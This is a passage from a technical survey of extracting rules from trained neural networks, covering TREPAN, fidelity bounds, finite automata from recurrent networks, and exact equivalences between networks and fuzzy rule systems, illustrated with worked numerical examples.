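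The assumption that outputs are near 0 or 1 can introduce errors even before step 1. A sigmoid unit whose sum exceeds its threshold by 0.05 outputs 0.51, so the next layer receives about half of a weight that the rule counts in full. Step 3 can also introduce errors, because a cluster that no training example needs may still matter for some other input. Towell and Shavlik accept that only copying out a unit link by link would rule out such differences.

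They tested the method on two problems from molecular biology, recognising promoters (the stretches of DNA where the expression of a gene begins) and recognising splice junctions (the points where a cell cuts superfluous material out of a gene). On the training examples, the extracted rules agreed with the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, compared with 87% and 86% for rules from the older kind of search. The promoter network had about 3,000 links, but its extracted rules contained only roughly as many conditions as the textbook rules the network started from, whereas the older search produced 322 rules.

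The rules agreed with the network much less often on training examples that the network misclassified, giving the same wrong answer only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. They are therefore of little use for finding out why the network makes mistakes, despite their high overall fidelity.

### Growing a tree from the network's answers

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, a pedagogical method. TREPAN does not use the network's weights, so it works on any classifier that can be queried. It replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's predictions, then grows a decision tree to match them.

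The tree starts as a single leaf. At each stage TREPAN expands the leaf n with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that end up at the leaf. A leaf with 40% of the inputs and a fidelity of 0.9 scores 0.04, so it comes before a leaf with 10% of the inputs and a fidelity of 0.7, which scores 0.03.

To split a leaf, TREPAN needs at least 1,000 inputs that reach it. If too few training examples reach the leaf, TREPAN generates random inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to it, and the network labels them. Ordinary tree-learning programs have fewer examples to work with as the tree gets deeper, but TREPAN can always make more. It picks the single yes-or-no question that best separates the classes, then tries to improve it by adding conditions to form an M-of-N question.

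TREPAN stops splitting a leaf once at least 95% of the inputs that reach it belong to one class, with 95% confidence. The tree assigns that class to the remaining inputs too, so it is not exactly equivalent to the network. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik also limited each tree to 15 internal nodes, so some leaves may have stayed more mixed than that. They say that in some domains a faithful tree would have to be very large.

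TREPAN generates random inputs by drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, which ignores correlations between features. In a medical data set, it might combine a child's height with an adult's weight. Its estimates of fidelity and purity are therefore based partly on inputs that never occur.

On test examples, the networks and trees compared as follows:

| Data set | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Internal nodes |
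| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

In all four cases the trees were more accurate than those that C4.5, a standard tree-learning program, produced directly from the data. For protein-coding DNA they were also smaller, with 10 internal nodes compared to C4.5's 155.

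### What a fidelity score establishes

Suppose a set of rules agrees with a network on all of n independently drawn test inputs. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the probability of such a perfect score is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is at least 5% only if

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, the rules therefore disagree with the network on at most about 3/n of inputs. A perfect score on 303 inputs, the size of the heart-disease data set, would give a bound of 1%, and a perfect score on 20,000, the size of the protein-coding set, a bound of 0.015%. By the same calculation, 59 unanimous answers from the network are enough to satisfy TREPAN's stopping rule.

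The bound holds only if the test inputs were not used to choose the rules. Towell and Shavlik measured their 99% and 93% on the training examples, which their method also uses to decide which links to delete, so these figures don't give such a bound.

A valid bound on a rule's error rate still allows rare exceptions. The network of Jagielski and colleagues gives a non-zero output for only one of its 16.8 million possible inputs. If a million random tests miss that input, the rule "the output is always zero" gets a bound of three in a million, which is correct. Lowering the bound to the true error rate takes about 50 million random tests, three times as many as testing every input once.

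The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. The rule "output 1 if both inputs exceed 0.5" agrees with the AND unit (the sigmoid unit with weights 2 and 2 and bias −3) whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5. A thousand tests in that region would give a bound of 0.3% on disagreement. But if both inputs lie between 0.5 and 0.75, the rule always gives 1 and the unit always gives 0, so the rule's fidelity there is zero.

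Going beyond sampling requires reasoning about whole ranges of inputs. Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, does this with validity interval analysis, which Craven and Shavlik describe as able to verify that an M-of-N rule is consistent with a network. In the AND unit, for example, if x₁ is between 0 and 0.5 and x₂ is between 0 and 1, then 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3 is between −3 and 0, so the unit's label is 0 throughout. This one calculation covers infinitely many inputs, but such checks can become intractable for large networks.

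### Cutting a continuous state into cells

Testing is even less conclusive for recurrent networks, because a small discrepancy may take many steps to show. In the early 1990s, several groups extracted finite automata from these networks by clustering. They ran the network on many strings, grouped the internal states it passed through into cells, treated each cell as one state of an automaton, and recorded which cell followed which on each input symbol.

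In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen (1994) argues that this procedure can return an automaton where none exists. In automata theory, two states count as the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input, and nearby states may not meet this condition. One of Kolen's examples is a system that doubles a number x at each step and drops the whole-number part. It outputs A if x is below 1/3, C if x is above 2/3, and B otherwise. The outputs are ABCBABCB starting from 0.2 and ABCBABCC starting from 0.201. The difference between the two numbers doubles at every step, from 0.001 at the first output to 0.128 at the eighth. Smaller cells do not solve the problem, because halving the initial difference only delays the point where the outputs differ by one step.

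Recurrent networks can also amplify small differences in their starting state. Kolen ran a network with three state units from a thousand starting points, all inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step some runs gave a different output from the rest, and after fifty steps their states had spread over the full range the network visits. An automaton built by dividing such a network's state space into cells appears nondeterministic, because one cell can lead to several others, although the network itself is deterministic.

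Kolen also objects that the result depends on how the observer draws the cells. For example, a wheel with a dot on it might make a quarter turn between observations. An observer who divides the wheel into quarters finds a deterministic automaton that cycles through four states. An observer who only distinguishes left from right sees the dot twice on the right and then twice on the left, so "right" is sometimes followed by "right" and sometimes by "left". The resulting two-state automaton is nondeterministic and allows sequences that the wheel never produces.

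In Kolen's own version, wheels turn at many different speeds. With two regions, each turn gives a run of r's and then a run of l's, whose lengths differ by at most one. Together, the runs from all the wheels form a language that no finite automaton can recognise, but that a context-free grammar, the next more powerful kind of description, can describe. With three regions, even a context-free grammar is not enough. These results depend on pooling the wheels, because a single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different sentences with two regions and at most seven with three, and a finite automaton can recognise any finite set of sentences.

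The weights, starting state and output threshold of a network that classifies strings determine which strings it accepts, however an observer divides up its internal states. If those strings form a regular language, there is exactly one smallest finite automaton that accepts them. Otherwise, no finite automaton does. Clustering the internal states produces a finite automaton in both cases, so later extraction methods compare the automaton's outputs with the network's and search for strings on which they differ.

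The objection that states diverge doesn't apply to every recurrent network. In the networks that Omlin and Giles constructed, each step shrinks small differences. Training can lead to the same behaviour. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* reports that networks trained for long enough can become true finite automata, because their states settle around attractors.

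Kolen grants that none of this matters to an engineer who trains a network only to obtain an automaton and then discards the network. The automaton can work even if it does not describe the network.

### Rules that replace a network and rules that explain it

Zhou makes the same distinction for rule extraction in general. Some people extract rules to get an accurate, readable classifier and use the network merely as a tool. Others want to understand how the network works. Researchers had been asking for both high fidelity and high accuracy, but the two conflict whenever the network is wrong, because rules faithful to the network must repeat its mistakes.

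TREPAN's results for promoters show how much this can matter. The trees disagreed with the networks on 14.3% of test sequences and were 3.0 percentage points less accurate. With only two classes, one of the two must be right whenever they disagree, so only the networks were right on about 8.7% of the sequences and only the trees on about 5.7%. The networks misclassified 9.4% of the sequences, and the trees got about three fifths of those right. Such corrections are useful if the trees are meant to replace the networks, but they make the trees less faithful as an explanation of them. As Zhou puts it, rules that are more accurate than the network "cannot tell us how the trained network actually works".

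Zhou would judge rules meant to replace a network without regard to fidelity, and rules meant to explain one without regard to accuracy. Comprehensibility matters in both cases, but it can conflict with fidelity. TREPAN's limit of 15 nodes keeps its trees readable but lowers their fidelity, while the older search method that Towell and Shavlik compared with their own needs many more rules to match a network closely.

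Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explanations of this kind "must be wrong". If a separate model matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. For decisions about bail or medical treatment, Rudin recommends training an interpretable model instead. One example is a list of three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score widely used in the US justice system.

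However, *NN2Rules* and Hara and Watanabe give exact rules for some trained networks, so explanations do not have to be wrong. If such rules are short, Rudin's practical point still holds, because people could use them in place of the network. If they only restate the network, as in the exact fuzzy translation of Castro, Mantas and Benítez, they are faithful but explain little. Rudin's dilemma also leaves out sound rules that cover only some inputs. For example, on the unit square, the rule "if either input is at most 0.5, the output is 0" is simpler than the AND unit and never wrong, and anyone can see when it does not apply.

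Rudin also objects that an explanation can predict a model's outputs well while relying on different features. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a surrogate could reproduce many of the predictions with a rule about race. Rudin thinks that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted COMPAS's scores with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions", which seems right for most extracted rules too.

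Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, defends simplification in principle. Scientists often explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law assumes that particles do not interact, which is useful because their interactions hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that emissions from roads spread only 5 km, but its users later dropped this assumption because it put too much of the blame on farms. Both models contain falsehoods, so falsehood alone does not make a simplification bad. Sullivan adopts the theory that a good simplification distorts only what makes no difference to the result. She finds that popular explanation methods, which score the importance of each input or describe what would have changed a decision, often fail this test.

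Sullivan's test gives mixed results for the M-of-N method. Deleting links that can never change whether a unit fires is harmless, but averaging weights is not when the threshold lies between two of the original sums. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails and use other equations at high pressure, but a fidelity of 93% does not show where extracted rules go wrong. The defence therefore works for extracted rules only if someone also finds out where they fail.

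### NeuroRule

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) return to the pedagogical approach in *NeuroRule*, using an evolutionary search. The networks are small by current standards, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 ReLU units, and classify patients in data sets on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. A population of 100 rule sets evolves over 200 generations through random changes and recombination. Each condition compares a feature, possibly multiplied by a constant or raised to a power, with a threshold or another feature. Every rule whose conditions hold casts a weighted vote for a class, and a default class applies if no rule's conditions hold.

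The search favours rule sets that agree with the network, and in some runs it also favours those with fewer conditions in total. Across the experiments, rule sets averaged between 39 and 197 conditions without this second objective and between 1.5 and 14 with it. Accuracy hardly changed and sometimes improved.

Although the search maximises fidelity, Kodavanti and colleagues report accuracy on the true diagnoses, so readers have to infer the fidelity. In one breast-cancer experiment, the network classified every familiar test input correctly, so the rules' accuracy on those inputs equals their fidelity. Both the long and the short rule sets scored 94.7%, so a default class and one or two conditions were enough to match the network on about 95% of these inputs. Fidelity is much harder to infer from accuracy in other experiments. In one on diabetes, the network scored 72.6% and the long rule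 sets 72.1%, so they could have disagreed on anywhere from 0.5% to 55% of inputs, depending on whether they made the same mistakes.

To test behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, Kodavanti and colleagues trained the networks only on patients whose measurements were all in the middle of the distribution and held back those with extreme values. In the same breast-cancer experiment, the network classified 75.9% of the extreme cases correctly, and the short rule sets 92.5%. With two classes, this gap means that the rules and the network disagreed on at least 16.6% of these patients, so fidelity fell from 94.7% on familiar inputs to at most 83.4% on unfamiliar ones. Kodavanti and colleagues take such gains in accuracy as a sign that the rules capture general principles in the data. By Zhou's distinction, the rules classify these patients better than the network does but are a poor guide to its behaviour.

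Another experiment was run as if the original data were no longer available. The search used random inputs within each feature's range, labelled by the network, much as TREPAN generates its queries. On the familiar breast-cancer inputs, where the network was always right, the long rule sets' agreement with it fell from 94.7% to 92.7%. In an experiment on heart disease, their accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.5%. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the rules now imitated the network in regions with few real patients, where its answers were unreliable.

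## Fuzzy rules from approximation to equality, 1992 to 2009

Most extracted rules give one fixed answer for a whole region of inputs, whereas the output of a sigmoid network changes smoothly. So does the output of a fuzzy rule system, which led several groups in the 1990s to claim that fuzzy rules and neural networks are equivalent. Some of their theorems prove only that each can approximate the other, while others prove equality.

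The condition of a fuzzy rule refers to a fuzzy set, whose membership function gives the degree to which each value belongs to it. For example, the degree for "hot" might be 0 below 20 °C and 1 above 30 °C, rising linearly in between. *From Shallow to Deep Interactions Between Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Machine Learning* (2019) describes fuzzy rules with precise conclusions, which the system combines according to how well each rule's condition matches the situation. These are Takagi–Sugeno–Kang rules. In Mamdani-type rules, the conclusion is also a fuzzy set, such as "fast" for a fan's speed, and the system has to convert the combined result into a number.

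A fan controller might have the rules "if it is warm, run the fan at 30%" and "if it is hot, run the fan at 80%". If the room is warm to degree 0.3 and hot to degree 0.6, a weighted sum of the conclusions gives 0.3 × 30 + 0.6 × 80 = 57%. A weighted average divides this by the total degree of 0.9 and gives about 63%. Some of the equalities below hold only for the sum and others only for the average.

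### Each can approximate the other

In *On the equivalence of neural networks and fuzzy expert systems* (1992), Buckley, Hayashi and Czogala proved that a fuzzy expert system can approximate any continuous feedforward network to any accuracy, and that a network can approximate any continuous fuzzy expert system with one block of rules. This follows because both families consist of continuous functions and can approximate every continuous function on a closed and bounded set.

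The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to rules or networks. Buckley, in *Approximation Paper*, extends it to networks, fuzzy expert systems, fuzzy controllers and continuous processes in general, any of which can approximate any other. Polynomials can also approximate every continuous function on such a set, so by this standard a neural network is equivalent to a polynomial.

In *Approximations Between Fuzzy Expert Systems and Neural Networks*, Hayashi and Buckley (1994) show how to write the rules down. For a network with m inputs between 0 and 1, they spread sample points evenly over the input space and record the network's outputs at each. Each point becomes one rule. The rule's condition is a fuzzy set whose membership degrees are the point's m coordinates, and its conclusion is a fuzzy set that encodes the recorded outputs in the same way. For a new input, the system averages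 the results of the rules for the nearest sample points.

The rule base is therefore a table of the network's outputs. Hayashi and Buckley say that these fuzzy sets "have no physical meaning", and they do not suggest replacing networks with such systems. They value the theorem because it shows that fuzzy expert systems can be computationally equivalent to networks.

The number of rules grows as the permitted error shrinks, because the sample points have to be closer together. For example, the output of the AND unit from the first section, σ(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3), changes by at most d if neither input changes by more than d. A grid of 10 by 10 sample points, each in the middle of its cell, puts every input within 0.05 of a point in both coordinates, so 100 rules keep the error below about 0.05. Reducing the error to a tenth of that takes 100 by 100 points, or 10,000 rules.

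Fuzzy rules can do better if their conditions overlap. Suppose each input has triangular fuzzy sets, each of which peaks at one grid line and falls to 0 at the next, and suppose the system multiplies degrees and averages conclusions. It then interpolates between the grid points, and its error depends on how sharply the output curves. For the AND unit, the error is at most about 0.096 times the square of the spacing, which leads to these counts:

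| Largest error | Rules that return the nearest answer | Rules that interpolate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 100 | 9 |
| 0.005 | 10,000 | 36 |
| 0.0005 | 1,000,000 | 225 |

Interpolation helps a great deal with two inputs, but the grid still has one rule for every combination of fuzzy sets. Six sets per input make 36 rules for two inputs and about 60 million for ten. Reducing the error tenfold requires roughly 10 to the power m/2 times as many rules with interpolation, and 10 to the power m times as many without it, where m is the number of inputs.

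For the opposite direction, Hayashi and Buckley train a network on the answers of a fuzzy expert system. They warn against training it only on the rules, since the network would not learn how the system combines them. In their proof, they choose a distance δ such that, in both systems, inputs within δ of each other give outputs that differ by less than ε/2. If the network and the expert system agree at a set of sample points, and every input lies within δ of one of these points, their outputs differ by less than ε everywhere.

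However, the proof has a gap. It fixes δ before training, but training changes how fast the network's output varies, so a network can fit every sample point and still be inaccurate between them. The general approximation theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but the proof does not show that training on the sample points will find it.

Li and Chen (2000), in *The equivalence between fuzzy logic systems and feedforward neural networks*, use a different argument to conclude that the two are "equivalent in essence". They treat fuzzy systems as a form of interpolation, represent ordinary networks by networks built from rectangular waves, and derive the equivalence from that. A finite number of rectangular steps with constant heights can approximate a smooth curve but cannot equal it, so this equivalence is also approximate.

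*On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks* (2019) sets a stricter standard, under which two methods are functionally equivalent only if they can implement exactly the same function with relatively few parameters. The grids above meet neither condition. Exact results avoid the growth in rules by using membership functions whose formulas match those of the network's units.

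### Radial basis functions as rules

A network built from fuzzy operations can easily match a fuzzy rule system exactly. In *Hybrid Neural Nets Can Be Fuzzy Controllers and Fuzzy Expert-Systems*, Buckley and Hayashi (1993) constructed networks that are computationally identical to a given fuzzy expert system. The most popular such design is ANFIS, which lays out a Takagi–Sugeno–Kang system as five layers. The layers compute the membership degrees, multiply them within each rule to get its weight, divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, multiply the result by the rule's conclusion, and add up these products. Standard network training can then adjust the rules.

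Such designs are still in use. *KANFIS* (2026) attaches several fuzzy sets to each connection and adds their membership degrees, first over the sets and then over the inputs. It treats the sum on a connection as a rule's firing strength. If the sets overlap, that strength can exceed 1, in which case it is not a degree of membership.

Jang and Sun (1993), in *Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems*, found an equality between two models that people had invented separately. A unit in a radial basis function network responds most strongly to inputs at its centre c, and its response fades with distance:

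exp(−[(x₁ − c₁)² + (x₂ − c₂)²] / s²)

where s sets the width. The network's output is a weighted sum or weighted average over its units. Jang and Sun's theorem has five conditions:

1. The network has as many of these units as the fuzzy system has rules.
2. The conclusion of each rule is a constant.
3. All membership functions within a rule are Gaussian (bell-shaped) and have the same width.
4. The system multiplies the degrees of a rule's conditions.
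5. The network and the fuzzy system both use a weighted sum, or both use a weighted average.

The proof relies on the fact that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. If "x₁ is near c₁" has degree exp(−(x₁ − c₁)²/s²) and "x₂ is near c₂" has degree exp(−(x₂ − c₂)²/s²), their product is exactly the unit's response. The unit's output weight becomes the rule's conclusion. Unlike the approximation theorems, the construction gives one rule per unit, with no error and for any number of inputs.

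Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal (1998), in *Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks and Fuzzy Inference Systems"*, argued that the list lacked a condition. In their example, two inputs have two fuzzy sets each, which make four rules, and every set appears in two of them. The equivalent network has four units with two centre coordinates each. These eight coordinates initially take only four different values because the centres lie on a grid. But training moves each centre separately, so the equivalent fuzzy system then needs eight membership functions, and a set such as "hot" ends up with two definitions for the same temperature input.

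Andersen and colleagues concluded that the theorem holds only if no two rules share a membership function, which excludes most fuzzy systems in practice. They proposed a revised list of seven conditions that allows sharing. The centres must stay on a grid, and units on the same grid line must have the same width for the corresponding input. Each unit has a separate width for each input, so different fuzzy sets no longer need equal widths.

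Jang replied that the original paper was only about "forward calculation", the function from input to output, and not about training. He is right that the equality holds for any fixed set of weights. The trained network in the example still equals a fuzzy system, but one with eight membership functions. The objection from Andersen and colleagues still matters to anyone who wants to read the rules, because training can preserve the equality while eliminating the fuzzy sets that the rules share. Their remedy greatly restricts training. With four inputs and three fuzzy sets per input, the network would have 81 units with 324 centre coordinates, of which training could vary only 12 independently.

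Jang and Sun's rules are fairly easy to read when the network is small, because each describes a region of the input space and gives the output there. However, *Additive Fuzzy Systems* (2018) points out that fuzzy rules need not be tied to words. The sets may simply divide up an axis. The paper also notes that simple fuzzy systems with Gaussian sets reduce to radial basis networks.

### Sigmoid networks and the interactive-or

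Most networks of the time used sigmoid units, which respond to a weighted sum of the inputs rather than to the distance from a centre. In *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997) proved an equality between such networks with one hidden layer and fuzzy rule systems, and concluded that people would no longer need to see networks as black boxes.

Write the network's k-th output as

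yₖ = β₁ₖσ(z₁) + β₂ₖσ(z₂) + … + βₘₖσ(zₘ)

where zⱼ is the weighted sum plus bias of hidden unit j, and βⱼₖ is the weight from hidden unit j to output k. The fuzzy system has one rule for each pair of a hidden unit and an output:

if zⱼ is A, then yₖ = βⱼₖ

The membership function of A is the sigmoid, so the rule applies to degree σ(zⱼ). The sum of the conclusions, each multiplied by its degree, is the formula for the network's output. A network with four hidden units and three outputs therefore equals a system of 12 rules for all real inputs. The system has to use a weighted sum because, with a weighted average, a system with a single rule would return βⱼₖ whatever the input.

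These rules are no easier to read than the network, since the condition "zⱼ is A" still contains a whole weighted sum. Benítez and colleagues wanted separate conditions on the separate inputs. That takes an operator * for which

σ(x + y) = σ(x) * σ(y)

Let a = σ(x) and b = σ(y). The definition of the sigmoid gives a/(1 − a) = eˣ and b/(1 − b) = eʸ. These ratios are odds, in the sense in which a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. If c = σ(x + y), then

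c/(1 − c) = eˣ⁺ʸ = eˣeʸ = ab / ((1 − a)(1 − b))

and solving for c gives

a * b = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

Benítez and colleagues called this operator the interactive-or. For x = 1 and y = 2, the two degrees are 0.731 and 0.881. Their product is 0.644, and the product of their complements, 0.269 and 0.119, is 0.032. Dividing the first product by the sum of both gives 0.644/0.676 = 0.953, which is σ(3). With more than two inputs, the operator multiplies the odds of all the degrees.

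For the AND unit, one can divide the bias equally between the inputs:

σ(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3) = σ(2x₁ − 1.5) * σ(2x₂ − 1.5)

Each condition has degree 0.5 when its input is 0.75, so it could read "the input is greater than about 0.75". If both inputs are 1, both conditions have degree 0.622 and the combined degree is 0.731. If one input is 1 and the other 0, the degrees are 0.622 and 0.182, and the combined degree is 0.269. The combined degrees are exactly the unit's outputs. After thresholding, the "interactive-or" computes AND in this example.

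The equal split is arbitrary, because any division of −3 between the two conditions gives the same function. For example, σ(2x₁ − 1) * σ(2x₂ − 2) has midpoints of 0.5 for the first input and 1 for the second. The theorem guarantees that the rule equals the unit, but it does not determine the rule's thresholds.

### Rules for every combination of hidden units

*Are artificial neural networks white boxes?* (Kolman and Margaliot, 2005) proved another equality with a Mamdani-type system, which it called the all-permutations fuzzy rule base. A forerunner, *A new approach to fuzzy modeling and control of discrete-time systems* (Margaliot and Langholz, 2003), derived a model of a changing system from fuzzy rules, and the model contained the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, a common activation function that is a sigmoid stretched to run from −1 to 1.

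Two Gaussian rules are enough to produce it:

if z is about 1, then the output is 1

if z is about −1, then the output is −1

Let the two conditions have degrees p = exp(−(z − 1)²/2) and q = exp(−(z + 1)²/2). The squares differ by 4z, so p/q = e²ᶻ. The weighted average of the conclusions is

(p − q)/(p + q) = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1) = tanh(z)

An ordinary sigmoid unit works the same way because σ(2z) = ½ + ½tanh(z). The AND unit is therefore equivalent to two rules about z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5: "if z is about 1, output 1" and "if z is about −1, output 0". When both inputs are 1, z is 0.5, and the rules apply to degrees 0.882 and 0.325. The weighted average of their outputs is 0.882/1.207 = 0.731, which matches the unit's output, σ(1).

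The wording of the rules is also partly a matter of choice here. If the centres are 10 and −10 instead of 1 and −1, and the Gaussians have variance 10 instead of 1, the ratio of the degrees is still e²ᶻ. "z is about 10" therefore works as well as "z is about 1", even if z never gets near 10.

A whole network with m hidden units adds up m such functions:

y = b + v₁tanh(z₁) + … + vₘtanh(zₘ)

The equivalent rule base has a rule for every combination of signs. With two hidden units, the rules are:

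| z₁ is about | z₂ is about | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | b + v₁ + v₂ |
| 1 | −1 | b + v₁ − v₂ |
| −1 | 1 | b − v₁ + v₂ |
| −1 | −1 | b − v₁ − v₂ |

The degree of each rule is the product of the degrees of its two conditions. If the conditions on z₁ have degrees p₁ and q₁ and those on z₂ have degrees p₂ and q₂, the four products add up to (p₁ + q₁)(p₂ + q₂). In the weighted average, the factor for z₂ cancels from the terms with v₁, which leaves v₁(p₁ − q₁)/(p₁ + q₁) = v₁tanh(z₁). The terms with v₂ likewise reduce to v₂tanh(z₂), so the average equals the network's output. The same argument holds for any m.

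This takes 2ᵐ rules for m hidden units, or 1,024 rules for ten units and over four billion for 32. The number of rules doesn't depend on the accuracy, which is an advantage over the approximation theorems, but it grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. This growth results from requiring a single rule base with a single weighted average. Using two rules for each hidden unit, averaging each pair separately and adding the averages produces the same function with 2m rules.

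According to Kolman and Margaliot's book *Knowledge-Based Neurocomputing* (2009), every rule base of this form also has a network equal to it, which makes it possible to insert knowledge into a network as well as extract it. *Knowledge extraction from support vector machines* (Duenyas and Margaliot, 2015) later extended the result to certain support vector machines.

However, the full rule base is usually too big to make the network understandable. After the proof, Kolman and Margaliot's book has a chapter on simplifying the rules, followed by one on extracting knowledge. Kolman and Margaliot (2007), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks Using the All-Permutations Fuzzy Rule Base*, applied the approach to a network that recognises digits on an LED display and reported a comprehensible description of what it had learned. The equality holds for the full rule base, so a simplified one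 equals the network only if each simplification leaves the output unchanged, which needs its own proof.

### Reading the rules

Benítez and colleagues tried their translation on a network that classifies iris flowers. One condition in the resulting rules is "sepal-width is not greater than approximately 137.500". The sepals in the data set are between 2.0 and 4.4 cm wide, so in ordinary language the condition is true of every flower.

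A sigmoid has no sharp cut-off, so the condition's membership degree depends on how "greater than approximately r" is defined. If it means that the degree reaches 0.9 at r, then the weight on sepal width is about −0.016, because σ(2.2) is 0.9 and 2.2 divided by 137.5 is 0.016. A real flower then satisfies the condition to a degree between 0.482 and 0.492. Setting the level at 0.75 instead would bring the degrees even closer to 0.5.

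In the interactive-or, a degree of 0.5 corresponds to even odds and has no effect on the result. The condition therefore has little effect, and that effect lowers the degree of the rule. Although the rule is an exact translation, a person who reads the condition as a true statement that supports the conclusion misunderstands it.

In 2002 Castro, Mantas and Benítez extended the method with another operator so that the thresholds would suit the range of the input variables. Simple algebra shows the limits of any exact repair of this kind. Making the sepal condition 50 times as steep and moving its midpoint to 3 cm gives it a degree of 0.69 for the narrowest sepals and 0.25 for the widest, so "not wider than about 3 cm" is a fair description.

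To keep the equality, the operator must then take the 50th root of this condition's odds before multiplying, and the unit's bias must change to offset the shift. The condition still changes the combined odds by only 4% across the full range of flowers. The threshold is sensible, but a reader now has to look inside the operator to learn that the condition has little effect.

An obvious objection to the interactive-or is that it merely renames addition. Any strictly increasing activation function f has a similar operator, a * b = f(f⁻¹(a) + f⁻¹(b)), which undoes the activation, adds, and applies the activation again. For tanh this gives (a + b)/(1 + ab). Duch (2004), in *Uncertainty of data, fuzzy membership functions, and multi-layer perceptrons*, finds the operator interesting but complains that such papers do not explain why sigmoids matter or what connects networks to rules with sharp conditions.

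The defence of this operator is that people already combine judgements this way. Mantas, Puche and Mantas (2006), in *Extraction of similarity based fuzzy rules from artificial neural networks*, identify it as the "symmetric sum", one of a family of operators called uninorms. Their example is a car whose features each receive a score from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). An ordinary fuzzy "and" gives a low result if any score is low, and an ordinary "or" gives a high result if any score is high. The symmetric sum combines two low scores into a lower one (0.3 and 0.3 give 0.155), combines two high scores into a higher one (0.7 and 0.7 give 0.845), and lets high and low scores offset each other (0.3 and 0.7 give 0.5).

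People do reason this way, but it doesn't suit every case. A car that scores 0.8 each for comfort, acceleration and price but 0.1 for safety gets a total of 0.877, higher than any of its individual scores. Probability gives a better justification for the operator. If a hypothesis starts with even odds, and two independent pieces of evidence would separately raise its probability to a and b, then together they raise it to exactly a * b.

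On this reading, a hidden unit combines evidence, which would be informative if one knew what hypothesis the evidence was for. But the equality does not supply that hypothesis. In the M-of-N method, the units' names came from the textbook rules that the network started with. A network trained from random weights has no such names, and its fuzzy rules refer to the hidden units only through their numerical conclusions. The objection therefore seems right about the theorem, and the defence helps only when someone has separately found out what a unit responds to.

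Mantas and colleagues write that an exact description of a network offers the "same comprehension, but with other words", and they look for a clearer description. They object that one earlier exact system has 2ᵐ rules for m hidden units, and that the interactive-or system, which has m rules with n conditions each, is also hard to follow. Their own system for a two-class classifier always has two rules.

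They first translate the network into a rule that they admit does not help: "if the network's output is positive, the class is 1; otherwise it is −1". They then replace this test with a sigmoid of steepness k and use the symmetric sum to break the output into one condition per hidden unit. Each condition concerns the similarity between the input and the unit's weight vector, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. The system's numerical output equals the network's label only in the limit as k grows, but its sign matches the label for every positive k because the weighted average of the two rules is positive exactly when the network's output is.

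Mantas and colleagues' first example is a network with two hidden units that computes exclusive-or on inputs of 1 and −1. With k = 50, the rule for class 1 requires the input's similarity to the second weight vector to be "approximately larger" than −0.06 and its similarity to the first to be "approximately smaller" than −0.06. The rule also includes the condition "−0.5 is approximately larger than 0", which represents the output bias and is effectively false for every input.

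The number −0.06 marks the point where a condition reaches degree 0.75 or 0.25, and that point depends on k. Raising k from 50 to 500 moves it to −0.10 without changing the network or any of its labels.

The rule also looks odd because the two weight vectors are almost identical, yet an input must resemble one and not the other. Mantas and colleagues resolve this by inspecting the vectors, which differ only in the bias component. That component is decisive only if the two inputs are very small or cancel each other out. If each input is 1 or −1, the two cancel when they differ, which is exclusive-or. This good explanation of the network came from the weights, but the rules helped by drawing attention to the comparison between the two vectors.

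Kolman and Margaliot (2009), in *Extracting symbolic knowledge from recurrent neural networks*, describe fuzzy rule bases as white boxes because they process information in a form that is easy to understand and verify. Duch disagrees, writing that large sets of fuzzy rules are often as opaque as any neural network. Judging by these translations, Duch is closer to the truth. A fuzzy rule base is readable if it has few rules and its sets keep their everyday meanings, but none of the equality theorems guarantees either condition for a trained network.

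Duch proposes keeping the rules sharp and treating the inputs as uncertain. In one of his examples, a cinema admits anyone aged 16 or over, but the person at the door can only estimate ages. If the estimate is 17 and the error has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 years, the probability that the visitor is old enough is 0.69. A sigmoid of the estimate with the right steepness gives 0.70, and it stays within about 0.01 of the true probability for every estimate. If the error instead has a logistic distribution, which is similar to the normal, the sigmoid equals the probability exactly.

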